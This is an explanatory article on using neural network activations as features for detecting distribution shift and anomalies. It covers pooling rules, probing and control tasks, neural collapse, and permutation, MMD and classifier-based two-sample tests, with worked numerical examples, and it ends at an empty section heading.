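# Using neural network activations as features for comparing data distributions and detecting anomalies

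## What activations are and what is compared

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a photograph or a sentence into an output such as a label or a next word. It does this in stages, called layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers to the next. An activation is the number that one unit of a layer outputs for a given input. Activations describe the input, often in a more useful form than the raw data. Researchers use them to test whether two data sets differ, to find single inputs that look unusual and, more recently, to detect when a model is working in an unusual way.

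### Layers, features and confidence

The simplest type of layer, a fully connected layer, computes all its activations with one formula:

h = σ(Wx + b)

Here x is the list of incoming numbers, W is a table of weights with one row per unit, and b holds one constant per unit, called the bias. Each unit multiplies each incoming number by the matching weight in its row, adds up the products and adds its bias. The function σ, called the nonlinearity, is then applied to each sum separately. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinearity, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer, because one linear map after another is still a linear map. In *MAGDiff*, Arnal, Hensel and colleagues (2024) write a whole network as a chain of these formulas, and note that a convolutional layer, which scans a picture patch by patch,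 fits the same formula with zeros in most of W.

For example, a layer of two ReLU units might receive the input (2, 1). Unit A has weights 1 and −1 and bias 0.5, so its sum is 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Unit B has weights −1 and 0.5 and no bias, so its sum is −2 + 0.5 = −1.5, which ReLU changes to 0. The layer's activations are (1.5, 0).

Suppose this is the last hidden layer, also called the penultimate layer, of a classifier that tells cats from dogs. Most methods would take (1.5, 0) from it as the feature vector. Another set of weights turns these features into one raw score per class, called a logit. With weights (2, 0) for cat and (1, 1) for dog, the logits are 3 and 1.5. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, so the final values are positive and sum to one. Here it gives the confidence vector, which is 0.82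 for cat and 0.18 for dog.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, split a classifier at this same place, into a feature extractor (everything up to the penultimate layer) and a classification layer. Researchers can freeze the extractor (stop changing its weights) and run any data through it, including data unlike anything in its training set. They can also cut the network at an earlier layer, or record an activation graph, which keeps more detail than the activations do because it stores each product of weight and incoming activation separately, before the unit adds them up.

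### One vector per input

A fully connected layer gives one list of numbers per input. A convolutional layer gives many lists because it repeats the same units at many positions in the picture. ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, ends with 512 units at each of 49 positions for a picture of the usual size, or 25,088 numbers in total. Averaging each unit over all positions leaves 512 numbers but loses where in the picture the unit was active. The skin-diagnosis framework in *CAMEO* (2026) averages activations this way at two depths of its network.

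Text raises the same problem, because each layer of a language model outputs one vector of activations per token (a word or piece of a word). Getting one vector for the whole text requires a pooling rule. The common ones are the mean over all tokens, the maximum of each unit over all tokens, and the vector of the last token. If one unit has activations 0, 0, 4, 0, 0 over five tokens, mean pooling gives 0.8, max pooling gives 4 and last-token pooling gives 0. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) explains that the mean dilutes a signal that only a few tokens carry, while the maximum preserves it but reacts more strongly to outliers. The last token is a sensible candidate because, in a typical language model, its activations can depend on every token before it.

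The choice of pooling rule makes a modest difference on average and a larger one for some concepts. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts, such as academic tone and hedging, in three open language models. A simple classifier on the pooled vectors ranked a text with the concept above a text without it 78.0% of the time under the best rule and 76.4% of the time under the last-token rule. For concepts of medium difficulty, the gap was 4 to 11 points. *Pool Me Wisely* (Ennadir, Smirnov and colleagues, 2025) tested the common rules on images, text and time series and found that none was best on every task. The paper's theory suggests one reason. Its bound on how far a small change in the tokens can move the pooled vector shrinks as the sequence gets longer under mean pooling, but not under the last-token rule. Mean pooling therefore suits tasks that depend on the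 whole sequence, but it can blur the details that other tasks depend on.

### The common procedure

From here, nearly all the methods follow the same steps. A researcher chooses an extractor and a layer, runs a set of reference data through it and records the features. Thousands of vectors are awkward to compare directly, so the researcher summarises them. For example, *Visual DNA*, by Ramtoula, Gadd and colleagues, fits a histogram or a bell curve to the activations of each unit, and the summary takes less than 15 megabytes however large the data set. The researcher then runs new data through the same frozen extractor, measures how far the new features lie from the summary, and applies a threshold to that distance to reach a decision.

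*CAMEO* compares new images with HAM10000, a public collection of close-up images of skin lesions. It summarizes the training images by the directions in which their features vary most. For each new image, R² measures how well those directions alone can rebuild its feature vector, and a value near 1 means an almost perfect reconstruction. The threshold is the score that 5% of the HAM10000 images that were not used for training fall below, which was 0.9426 at one of the two layers. Any image with a lower score counts as foreign, so about 95% of future images similar to those in HAM10000 should pass.

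The same features can also measure how far a whole data set has shifted from a reference set. The shift in each feature is its mean over the new images minus its mean over the reference images, divided by its standard deviation over the reference images. The overall shift is the average absolute value of the feature shifts.

### Three questions that share the same features

A two-sample test checks whether two batches of data come from the same distribution. The starting hypothesis is that they do, and the test rejects it when the batches differ by more than chance would plausibly produce. It can reject even when no single input looks odd.

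One can also ask whether a single input is unusual. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) notes that shift detection becomes anomaly detection when only one new example is available. Single-input detectors applied to a whole batch often miss changes in the population, according to *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022). For example, if a hospital's share of pneumonia patients jumps, every X-ray may still look ordinary for its class, because only the mix has changed.

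The remaining question is whether the model reached this output in an unusual way. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, separates this question from ordinary anomaly detection. Detecting strange inputs cannot answer it, because a model may process an innocuous input abnormally or a strange input normally.

### What can change between training and use

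Covariate shift means that the inputs change but the correct label for each input does not. For example, a classifier trained on photographs of animals faces covariate shift when it is given cartoons of them, because a drawn cat is still a cat. In symbols, the distribution p(x) of inputs changes, but the probability p(y|x) of label y given input x stays the same.

Under label shift, the class proportions p(y) change, but the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x|y), stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. In its training data, 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January, the model suddenly classifies 5% of patients as having it. Infected lungs look the same as before, but more patients have them.

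An unseen class is a more severe change, because none of the classifier's possible outputs is correct. Li and colleagues give the example of a cat-dog classifier that receives a picture of an airplane. It may classify the picture as "cat" with high confidence if the picture happens to contain features that separate cats from dogs.

These cases usually occur together in real data. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained ResNet-18 on one collection of aerial photographs and tested it on another, using only classes found in both. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. The two collections differ in geography and in how the images were acquired, and the experiment doesn't show which difference caused the drop.

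### False positives, power and AUROC

Any threshold can produce two types of error, false positives and missed detections. The false positive rate is the share of normal cases that a detector wrongly flags. In a two-sample test, it is the probability of reporting a difference between batches from the same distribution, and testers usually fix it in advance at 5%. Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference, and it depends on the size of the difference and of the batches. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, describe how to estimate power by simulation. The procedure is to draw a batch from each of two different distributions, run the test, repeat this many times, and count the share of runs in which the test detects a difference.

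For detectors that score single inputs, researchers usually report AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random anomaly above a random normal input. If three anomalies have scores 3, 5 and 8 and three normal inputs have scores 1, 2 and 4, the anomaly has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average.

AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors but somewhat misleading about how well they work in practice. The best single-image detector that Almansour and Tonguz ran on the aerial photographs had an AUROC of 0.77. At a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the foreign images, it also flagged 85% of the familiar ones. AUROC also does not depend on how rare anomalies are. If 10 inputs in 10,000 are anomalous, a detector with a false positive rate of 5% raises about 500 false alarms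 and at most 10 correct ones.

### Why not compare the pixels

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, and two-sample tests lose power as the list grows. Reddi and colleagues showed this for two popular families of tests, which compare whole vectors through the distances or similarities between pairs of points. Others had believed that dimension did not affect these tests' power, partly because the error in estimating the test statistic does not grow with dimension. To make the comparison fair, Reddi and colleagues added dimensions while holding constant the KL divergence, a standard measure of how distinguishable two distributions are. In one simulation, the distributions were two round clouds of points, identical except that their centres were one unit apart along a single axis. Power fell with dimension at every test setting they tried.

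A short calculation shows why. Suppose we draw 100 points from each cloud, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and measure the squared distance between the two averages. The true separation adds 1 to this distance, and chance adds an amount in every dimension that varies from draw to draw. In 100 dimensions, the chance part has a standard deviation of 0.28, so the extra 1 is easy to detect. In 10,000 dimensions, the standard deviation is 2.8, and the extra 1 is too small to detect reliably. The effect is somewhat weaker for real pixels, because neighbouring pixels tend to resemble each other. Raw text is hard to compare for a more basic reason, which is that two sentences can mean the same thing even if they differ in length and share no words.

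Features describe each input with fewer numbers, computed by a network that has already learned which differences matter for some task. Rabanser and colleagues compared features with raw pixels on small images of digits and everyday objects, under shifts such as added noise, rotations and missing classes. With 50 new images, tests on the raw pixels detected the shift 26% of the time and tests on a classifier's confidence vectors 47% of the time. With 10,000 images the figures were 72% and 79%, so the advantage was larger with less data. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that many different inputs map to the same short vector, so a test on these vectors cannot detect a shift that moves data only among those inputs.

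### Why batches are easier than single inputs

Suppose a feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the reference data, and its mean shifts to 0.2 on the new data. This shift can't be detected from a single input. A detector that flags the top 5% of reference values would flag 7.4% of the new inputs, and its AUROC would be 0.56, barely above chance (0.5).

Now take 400 inputs from each side and compare the averages. The average of 400 values has variance 1/400, and the difference between two such averages has variance 2/400. Dividing the shift by the square root of that variance gives

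z = 0.2 / sqrt(2/400) = 2.8

Without a shift, z would land beyond 1.96 in either direction only 5% of the time. A test with that threshold would detect this shift in about 80% of attempts. With batches of 50, z is 1.0 and the detection rate drops to about 17%. These figures assume that the tester knew which feature to look at. Testing all 512 features of a ResNet-18 requires a much larger z for each one to keep the overall false positive rate at 5%. If only one feature has moved, the detection rate with 400 inputs then falls to about 14%.

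Almansour and Tonguz tested windows of 16, 32 and 64 aerial photographs and also found that detection generally improved as the window grew, although some tests were already reliable at 16. The six methods that scored one image at a time stayed between 0.71 and 0.77 AUROC. A drone in flight must collect all the images in a window before the test can start, so larger windows delay detection.

Batches lose their advantage when the change is large but rare. An input 6 standard deviations out would be obvious by itself, but in a batch of 400 it moves the average by only 0.015 standard deviations, for a z of 0.2. Rabanser and colleagues saw a milder version of this. With 50 new images, their best method detected a shift 61% of the time when it affected every image and 24% when it affected one in ten. They suggested that outlier detection might work better when few images are affected.

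## What a network's features keep and what they discard

A test on features can only detect differences that the features preserve. Researchers often justify using features by saying they capture "task-relevant structure", a phrase that covers three separate claims. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

### Readable, used and transferable

Let h(x) be the feature vector of an input x, and let z be some property of x, such as the tense of a sentence. The property is readable if a simple classifier trained on h(x), called a probe, can predict z for new inputs. The network uses the property if changing only the part of h(x) that carries z changes the network's output. The features are transferable if a simple method does better on h(x) than on the raw input or on the features of an untrained network, for a task that the network was not trained for.

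A property can be read from a network's activations even if the network has no reason to use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version they used only the roughly 70,000 pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the decision. They then froze the network and trained a probe to tell past from present in other sentences. The probe was right 82.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It did about as well (82.9%) on a network trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. Most of the information about tense came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, both figures fell to about 63%, still above chance.

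That experiment shows that the training task did not require tense, but not what the network computes with it. Testing that directly requires changing the features. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) did this with a vision transformer that counts shapes in a picture. The model keeps one vector for each patch of the picture and a summary vector, from which it produces its answer. They copied vectors from a run on one picture into a run on a picture with a different count and checked whether the answer changed. In the final layers, a probe could predict the count from an object's patch vector with more than 90% accuracy, but copying that vector left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, probes on the same patches did poorly, but copying their vectors could change the answer from 2 to 1. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that the summary vector already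 contains the count by the final layers, so the model no longer uses the patch vectors. They tested one model on artificial pictures and used 20 pairs of pictures for the copying.

Later work found the same gap in other models. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), a probe on the small language model OLMo-2-1B accurately recovered the quantity that an ideal predictor would track, but replacing the model's entire internal vector did not have the expected effect on its output. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examined models that solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Removing the directions that the probes had found did about as much damage as removing random ones, while replacing the whole state had a much larger effect, so the models depended on something in the state that the probes had not found.

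Such removals are hard because, as *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) explains, an intervention has to remove the target property completely and leave unrelated information intact. If traces remain, a property the network uses may look unused, and if the removal damages other information, the property may look more important than it is.

A two-sample test for distribution shift responds to any change in the features, whether or not the network uses what changed. It could reject because the new sentences are in a different tense, even if the model's accuracy stays the same.

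### Checking what a probe has learned

The definition of readability specifies a simple probe because, if no two inputs share a feature vector, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from the features, just as it could from the raw input. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. Their example task was labelling each word of a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using the activations of the language model ELMo. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label and kept it the same in all sentences. These labels follow no grammatical rule, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

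A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units kept the real accuracy at 97.2% and cut the control accuracy to 80.6%. Selectivity and accuracy can also rank layers differently. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise.

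Features that carry a word's identity also help a probe on a control task with random labels, which suggests that the task doesn't fully isolate the probe's own contribution. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that it does. The paper's prompt-based probe reached 74.5% on such a task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had indicated the opposite.

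Control tasks are still used, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as a standard check. A control has to test for the specific shortcut a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying an internal state from a written-out chain of reasoning will let a model answer correctly straight away. Copying works more often for states from early in the chain, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. To control for this, the labels are shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

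### What training adds

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one separates the effect of training from that of the architecture. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) did this for visual similarity. The researchers showed people a small image patch and two distorted copies, asked which copy was closer to the original, and collected 484,000 judgements. To measure the distance between two images with a network, they scaled the activations at each position to length one, took squared differences, averaged over positions and summed over layers. A network's score is the share of human choices that match its distances. People do not score 100% because they disagree with each other. If four in five prefer one copy, two randomly chosen people agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

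| Distance computed on | Traditional distortions (%) | Outputs of real image software (%) | All test sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 59.9 | 60.3 | 63.2 |
| Untrained network | 60.5 | 61.1 | 64.3 |
| Network trained without labels (BiGAN) | 69.8 | 64.4 | 68.4 |
| Image classifier (AlexNet) | 70.6 | 65.0 | 68.9 |
| Another person | 80.8 | 69.5 | 73.9 |

The last column also includes distortions produced by neural networks. Overall, the classifier closed about half of the gap between raw pixels and people, and the untrained network closed about a tenth. Training with or without labels made little difference. These networks were not trained to judge similarity, so the results are evidence that their features transfer.

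Better classifiers do not always give similarity measures that agree better with people. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites evidence that the two can be negatively correlated, and questions whether similarity measures need deep features at all. Similarity also depends on which aspect is being compared. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle, and a fixed distance can give only one answer. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) tested metrics on picking the odd image out when a text prompt specifies the kind of similarity to use. LPIPS, Zhang and colleagues' metric, was right 46.2% of the time. DreamSim, which was tuned on human similarity judgements, reached 50.5%, Google's general-purpose Gemini 3.1 Pro 62.0%, and a smaller model trained for the task 65.0%. A shift detector that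 uses a fixed feature distance has the same limitation, because the choice of network determines which kinds of difference count.

Untrained networks can still be useful, but they respond to different properties of an image than trained networks do. In *Demystifying Randomly Initialized Networks for Evaluating Generative Models*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2023) searched for the real photographs whose features were most similar to those of a generated face. A trained classifier retrieved adults wearing caps, like the person in the generated picture. Untrained networks retrieved faces with similar colours and brightness but of varied age and gender.

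Lee and colleagues altered a set of 50,000 photographs and measured how far the features moved, using the Fréchet distance (a measure of the gap between two sets of features, explained in a later section). With the trained classifier, replacing three quarters of the photographs with images from other data sets produced a distance 3.2 times as large as strongly changing the colours did. With an untrained transformer, the colour change produced a distance 14 times as large as the replacement did. When the researchers compared image generators in five pairs, trained and untrained features agreed on the better generator in four. The researchers recommend using both kinds of features. Distances from untrained convolutional networks varied a lot with the random starting weights, in some cases by nearly half their average, while those from untrained transformers varied much less.

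### Neural collapse

Training also removes information. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when a classifier keeps training after it has stopped making mistakes on its training data. They trained 480 models of three architecture types on seven image collections. For each class c they tracked the class mean μ_c of the penultimate-layer features, the mean μ_G of all features, and the spread within classes:

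Σ_W = average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ over all training images

As training continued, Σ_W shrank towards zero, so all images of a class moved towards the same point. The class means also spread out evenly around μ_G. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means, measured from μ_G, approached −1/(C − 1). This limit is −1 for two classes, whose means lie on opposite sides of μ_G, and −0.11 for ten classes, an angle of about 96 degrees. The weights of the classification layer lined up with the class means, and the classifier ended up choosing the class with the nearest mean. Papyan and colleagues call these changes neural collapse.

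In the extreme case, a cat-dog classifier's features would keep only the class, so all cat images would share one feature vector and all dog images another. If kittens replaced all the adult cats in the new data, the features would stay the same and no test on them could detect the change. A test could still detect label shift, because the proportion of images with each vector would change.

*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that neural collapse does not appear on test images for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Papyan and colleagues found that accuracy on new images improved as collapse progressed, but the later paper describes several settings in which more collapse on the training data goes with worse results, both on new images of the same kind and on other tasks.

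Whether collapse is harmful depends on the purpose. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, measured collapse in different layers of one network trained on 100 classes, and tested each layer on four collections of images from other classes. Layers with more collapse were better at detecting these unfamiliar images (correlation 0.77) but worse as input to a new classifier for them (−0.60). Tight clusters leave more empty space where an unfamiliar image can stand out, but they lose details that another task might need. This is one reason the choice of layer matters in shift detection.

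Layers differ in other ways too, so the correlations alone do not show that collapse is the cause. Harun and colleagues controlled collapse directly. In the main part of the network, they added a training penalty that pushes each feature vector away from its nearest neighbour, which keeps the features varied. After the main part, they placed a small network that encourages collapse, and used its output for detection. The combined network did well on both tasks.

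### When every input maps to one point

In neural collapse, the labels keep the classes apart. Anomaly detectors often have examples of only one class, the normal one, and then nothing in the training objective keeps anything apart. Reiss, Cohen and colleagues, in *PANDA*, start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and adapt it to normal images by minimising the compactness loss:

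L = sum over normal images x of ‖ψ(x) − c‖²

Here ψ(x) is the feature vector of image x and c is a fixed centre, usually the average of the original features. The aim is to draw normal images together so that anomalies stand out. But the loss is zero if the network maps every input to c, which makes anomalies indistinguishable from normal images.

During adaptation, detection first improves and then deteriorates. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose normal images lie at an average distance of 10 from the centre and an anomaly lies at 15, a ratio of 1.5. Early in the adaptation these distances might become 4 and 10, a ratio of 2.5. If training continues, both distances approach zero, and so does the gap between them. Reiss and colleagues observed this rise and fall on one class of a photograph collection, and detection accuracy followed the same curve.

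The simplest remedy is to stop training early, after 15 passes through the data on CIFAR-10. There is no ideal way to choose that number without anomalies to validate on. The second remedy scores each test image with several saved versions of the network. For each version, it divides the image's distance by the average distance for normal images, and it keeps the highest ratio. The third penalises changes to the weights, especially those to which the original ImageNet task was most sensitive. With these methods, Reiss and colleagues raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.901, the best earlier result, to 0.962.

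### Artifacts and brittle cues

Features can also carry cues that people would not use for the task. *DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) shows that the "Siberian husky" output of a ResNet-18 gives high scores to pictures with snowy backgrounds. It also lists cases from earlier research, including watermarks in photograph collections and coloured band-aids in pictures used to train skin-cancer classifiers.

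*DORA* looks for such units without access to the training data. It generates images that strongly activate each unit in a layer and records how the other units respond. Two units are close if they respond similarly to each other's images. A unit far from all the others may have learned something foreign to the task, such as a watermark. The method assumes that an artifact looks unlike the legitimate concepts in the layer, so it may miss a cue like snow, which here is mixed into a unit that also responds to dogs.

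Cues that people would overlook can help a detector. Mai, Davies and Griffin (2021), in *Brittle Features May Help Anomaly Detection*, froze a "teacher" network and trained a "student" network to reproduce its outputs on normal images only. The student's error serves as the anomaly score because it should be larger on unfamiliar images. One teacher was trained with SimCLR, a method that needs no labels. Its features predicted the CIFAR-10 classes with 65.0% accuracy, the highest of any teacher except the supervised benchmark, but its detection AUROC was 0.518, barely above chance. A teacher trained to classify a different set of photographs had a lower class accuracy (56.7%) but a detection AUROC of 0.808.

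Mai and colleagues suggest that good detection also depends on brittle features, which small changes to the input can alter. If a feature hardly varies among normal images, even a slight deviation stands out. They measured brittleness by how strongly the student's error reacts to small changes in the input, and found that it was generally higher for teachers that detected anomalies better. This correlation is based on few networks, only four for X-ray scans of parcels. On those scans, a teacher trained to recognise how far an image had been rotated reached an AUROC of 0.964, against 0.764 for an ImageNet classifier. Mai and colleagues conclude that the choice of features matters more than the choice of detector, but the rotation features are an exception, because their AUROC was only 0.601 when they were scored by their distance from the normal average, adjusted for the spread of the normal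 data.

Sensitivity to such cues can also mislead. Lee and colleagues found that trained features reacted about as strongly to barely noticeable noise as to obvious blur. If a clinic switched to plasters of a different colour, a detector that relies on a skin classifier's features might flag the clinic's images even though the lesions had not changed. The warning would be justified if the classifier uses the plasters in its diagnosis, because its accuracy may then fall. Otherwise, it would be a false alarm.

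## Testing whether two data sets differ, using hidden features

To run a two-sample test on features, a researcher has to work out how much two batches from the same distribution would differ by chance.

### The test step by step

A researcher runs a reference batch and a new batch through the same frozen extractor. The null hypothesis is that both batches come from one distribution. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, divide the rest into four steps:

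1. Choose a significance level α, usually 0.05. This is the false positive rate that the researcher accepts.
2. Compute a test statistic, a single number that grows as the batches move apart.
3. Compute the p-value, the probability of a statistic at least this large if the null hypothesis were true.
4. Reject the null hypothesis if the p-value is below α.

The p-value usually comes from shuffling the labels "reference" and "new". If the null hypothesis is true, these labels are arbitrary, so shuffling them should give statistics about as large as the original. Suppose one feature has the values 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8 on four reference images and 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.6 on four new ones. The averages are 0.45 and 1.2, a gap of 0.75. There are 70 ways to split eight values into two labeled groups of four, and only the original split and the same split with the labels swapped give a gap this large.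 The p-value is 2/70, or about 0.029, so the test rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

Larger batches have too many splits to list, so researchers draw a random sample of them. Kirchler, Khorasani and colleagues used 1,000 in *Two-sample Testing Using Deep Learning* (2020). Testing many splits takes little computation because the network processes each input only once, and each split only reshuffles the labels.

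### Why a poor extractor costs power but not validity

For any function f that is fixed in advance, Lipton and colleagues give a short chain of implications, where P and Q are the two data distributions:

P = Q ⟹ p(x) = q(x) ⟹ p(f(x)) = q(f(x))

If two data sets come from the same distribution, their features do too, whatever network computes them. The test's false positive rate therefore stays at α even if the network is badly trained, trained for an unrelated task or not trained at all. The quality of the network affects only the test's power.

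Two data sets can differ even when their features have the same distribution. For example, an extractor that gives every input the same vector produces a p-value of 1 on any pair of data sets. A rejection is evidence that the data sets differ, but failing to reject is much weaker evidence that they are the same, because the batches may be too small or the extractor may discard the difference.

It is unclear how often feature extractors discard a real difference. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) point out in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* that tests on non-invertible features cannot be guaranteed to catch every shift. Rabanser and colleagues speculate that undetectable shifts are very rare unless someone creates them on purpose. Neural collapse gives some reason to doubt this, at least for the last layers of a heavily trained classifier.

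The false positive guarantee also assumes that the inputs are independent draws. Consecutive video frames are not independent, so shuffling them one by one would understate how much two clips differ by chance.

### Why the extractor must not learn from the tested samples

The chain of implications holds only if f does not depend on the inputs under test. Take two batches of 50 points from the same distribution, with 1,000 independent features of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Along any direction chosen in advance, the two batch averages typically differ by about 0.2. Along the line that joins the two averages, they differ by about 6.3, because that direction combines the chance differences in all 1,000 features. A permutation test that used this direction as the extractor and only then shuffled the labels would reject almost every time, although there is no shift. The same problem arises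 if the extractor is a network trained to separate the two batches.

One could retrain the network after every shuffle, but that takes a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues instead train on one part of the data, then compute the statistic and shuffle the labels on the other, which leaves fewer inputs for the test. Kirchler and colleagues avoid this split by training the extractor on a separate, related data set. They prove that, with enough data, such a test detects any difference if the related task is close enough to the real one, but the theorem doesn't provide a way to check how close it is.

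A classifier's own training images are a poor reference batch for the same reason. Their features can cluster more tightly than those of new images of the same kind, so a test might report a shift where there is none. Lipton and colleagues split a collection of handwritten digits into three parts of 20,000 images, trained the classifier on one, and compared the other two.

### Comparing feature means

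The simplest statistic is the distance between the average feature vectors. With n reference inputs x, m new inputs y and an extractor φ, Kirchler and colleagues compute

D = mean of φ(x) − mean of φ(y)

S = nm/(n + m) · ‖D‖²

The factor in front keeps the distribution of S stable across batch sizes when there is no shift. Suppose a network has two independent features with standard deviation 1, and the averages of two batches of 50 differ by 0.3 in one feature and 0.4 in the other. Then ‖D‖² is 0.25 and S is 25 × 0.25 = 6.25. Without a shift, S would be at least this large about 4.4% of the time, so the test narrowly rejects the hypothesis of no shift at the 5% level. A second version, T = nm/(n + m) · DᵀΣ⁻¹D, uses the features' covariance matrix Σ to adjust for features that vary a lot or move together.

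Kirchler and colleagues tested whether the statistics could separate pairs of similar groups. One pair was photographs of Boeing 737s and 747s, with features from a network trained on ImageNet. Another was Irish wolfhounds and Scottish deerhounds, with features from a small network trained on 118 other breeds. Compared with the closest competing method, the new tests cut the rate of missed detections by up to 35 percentage points. One competitor was a classifier trained on the same features, so better features cannot fully explain why it did worse. A likely reason is that it needs some of the data for training.

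The tests also worked with features learned without labels, though less well. Using features from a network trained to compress brain scans from another project, the second version detected a difference between the scans of 490 cognitively normal people and 314 people with Alzheimer's disease (p = 0.000095).

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Two distributions can have the same mean and still differ. If a feature is always 0 in one data set and equally often −1 or 1 in the other, both averages are 0, and a test on the means has nothing to detect. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares similarities between pairs of points instead:

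MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

Here E is an average over random draws, x and x′ come from one data set, and y and y′ come from the other. The kernel k measures how similar two points are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as points get further apart. Rabanser and colleagues set σ to the median distance between all the points.

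In the example, with σ = 1, two draws from the −1/1 data have an average similarity of 0.51, and two draws from the constant data have a similarity of 1. One draw from each data set gives an average similarity of 0.37. MMD² is therefore 0.51 + 1 − 2 × 0.37, or about 0.77. It would be 0 if the distributions were identical. Researchers also use kernel distances of this type to score image generators.

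With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. That guarantee is about unlimited data, and a Gaussian kernel on raw images can need very large batches. Liu and colleagues therefore train the kernel:

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] · q(x, y)

Here κ is a Gaussian kernel on the features, q is a Gaussian kernel on the raw inputs, and ε is a number between 0 and 1. The factor q keeps the kernel somewhat sensitive to every difference in the raw inputs, so a test with enough data can detect shifts that φ discards. The method fits φ and the other parameters on the training part of the data by maximising MMD² divided by the standard deviation of its estimate, which approximately maximises power for large batches.

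The hardest image test compared CIFAR-10's test images with CIFAR-10.1, a newer set that other researchers had collected as an equivalent. Classifiers score lower on CIFAR-10.1, but an earlier classifier-based test had not found a significant difference between the images. With 1,000 images from each set for training and 1,031 for testing, the learned kernel detected a difference in 74.4% of runs, while a Gaussian kernel with a tuned width detected one in 31.6%. The gain was much smaller on data with four measurements from particle collisions, where the average rates were 57.9% for the learned kernel and 56.4% for the Gaussian kernel.

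*AutoSciDACT* (2025), a paper on two-sample tests with learned features, compares real CIFAR-10 test images with images from a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 and reports only a relatively small deviation.

### Classifier-based tests

A researcher can also train a classifier to tell the two batches apart and then measure its accuracy on inputs kept out of training. If the batches come from the same distribution, no classifier can beat chance except by luck. If the classifier gets 60 out of 100 inputs right, a test at the 5% level rejects the hypothesis that the distributions are the same, because coin flips would do at least that well only 2.8% of the time.

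Accuracy gives a near-certain guess the same weight as a marginal one. *Classification Logit Two-sample Testing by Neural Networks* (Cheng and Cloninger, 2019) accounts for the classifier's confidence by using its raw score f(x), the logarithm of the odds that x belongs to the reference batch. The test statistic is the average of f over the held-out reference inputs minus its average over the held-out new ones. An ideally trained f equals log(p(x)/q(x)), where p and q are the densities of the reference and new data, so it also indicates which inputs are over-represented in each batch.

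Liu and colleagues proved that the accuracy and score versions of the test both amount to MMD tests with particular kernels. On CIFAR-10.1, the accuracy version detected the difference in 45.2% of runs and the score version in 52.9%.

### Black-box shift detection

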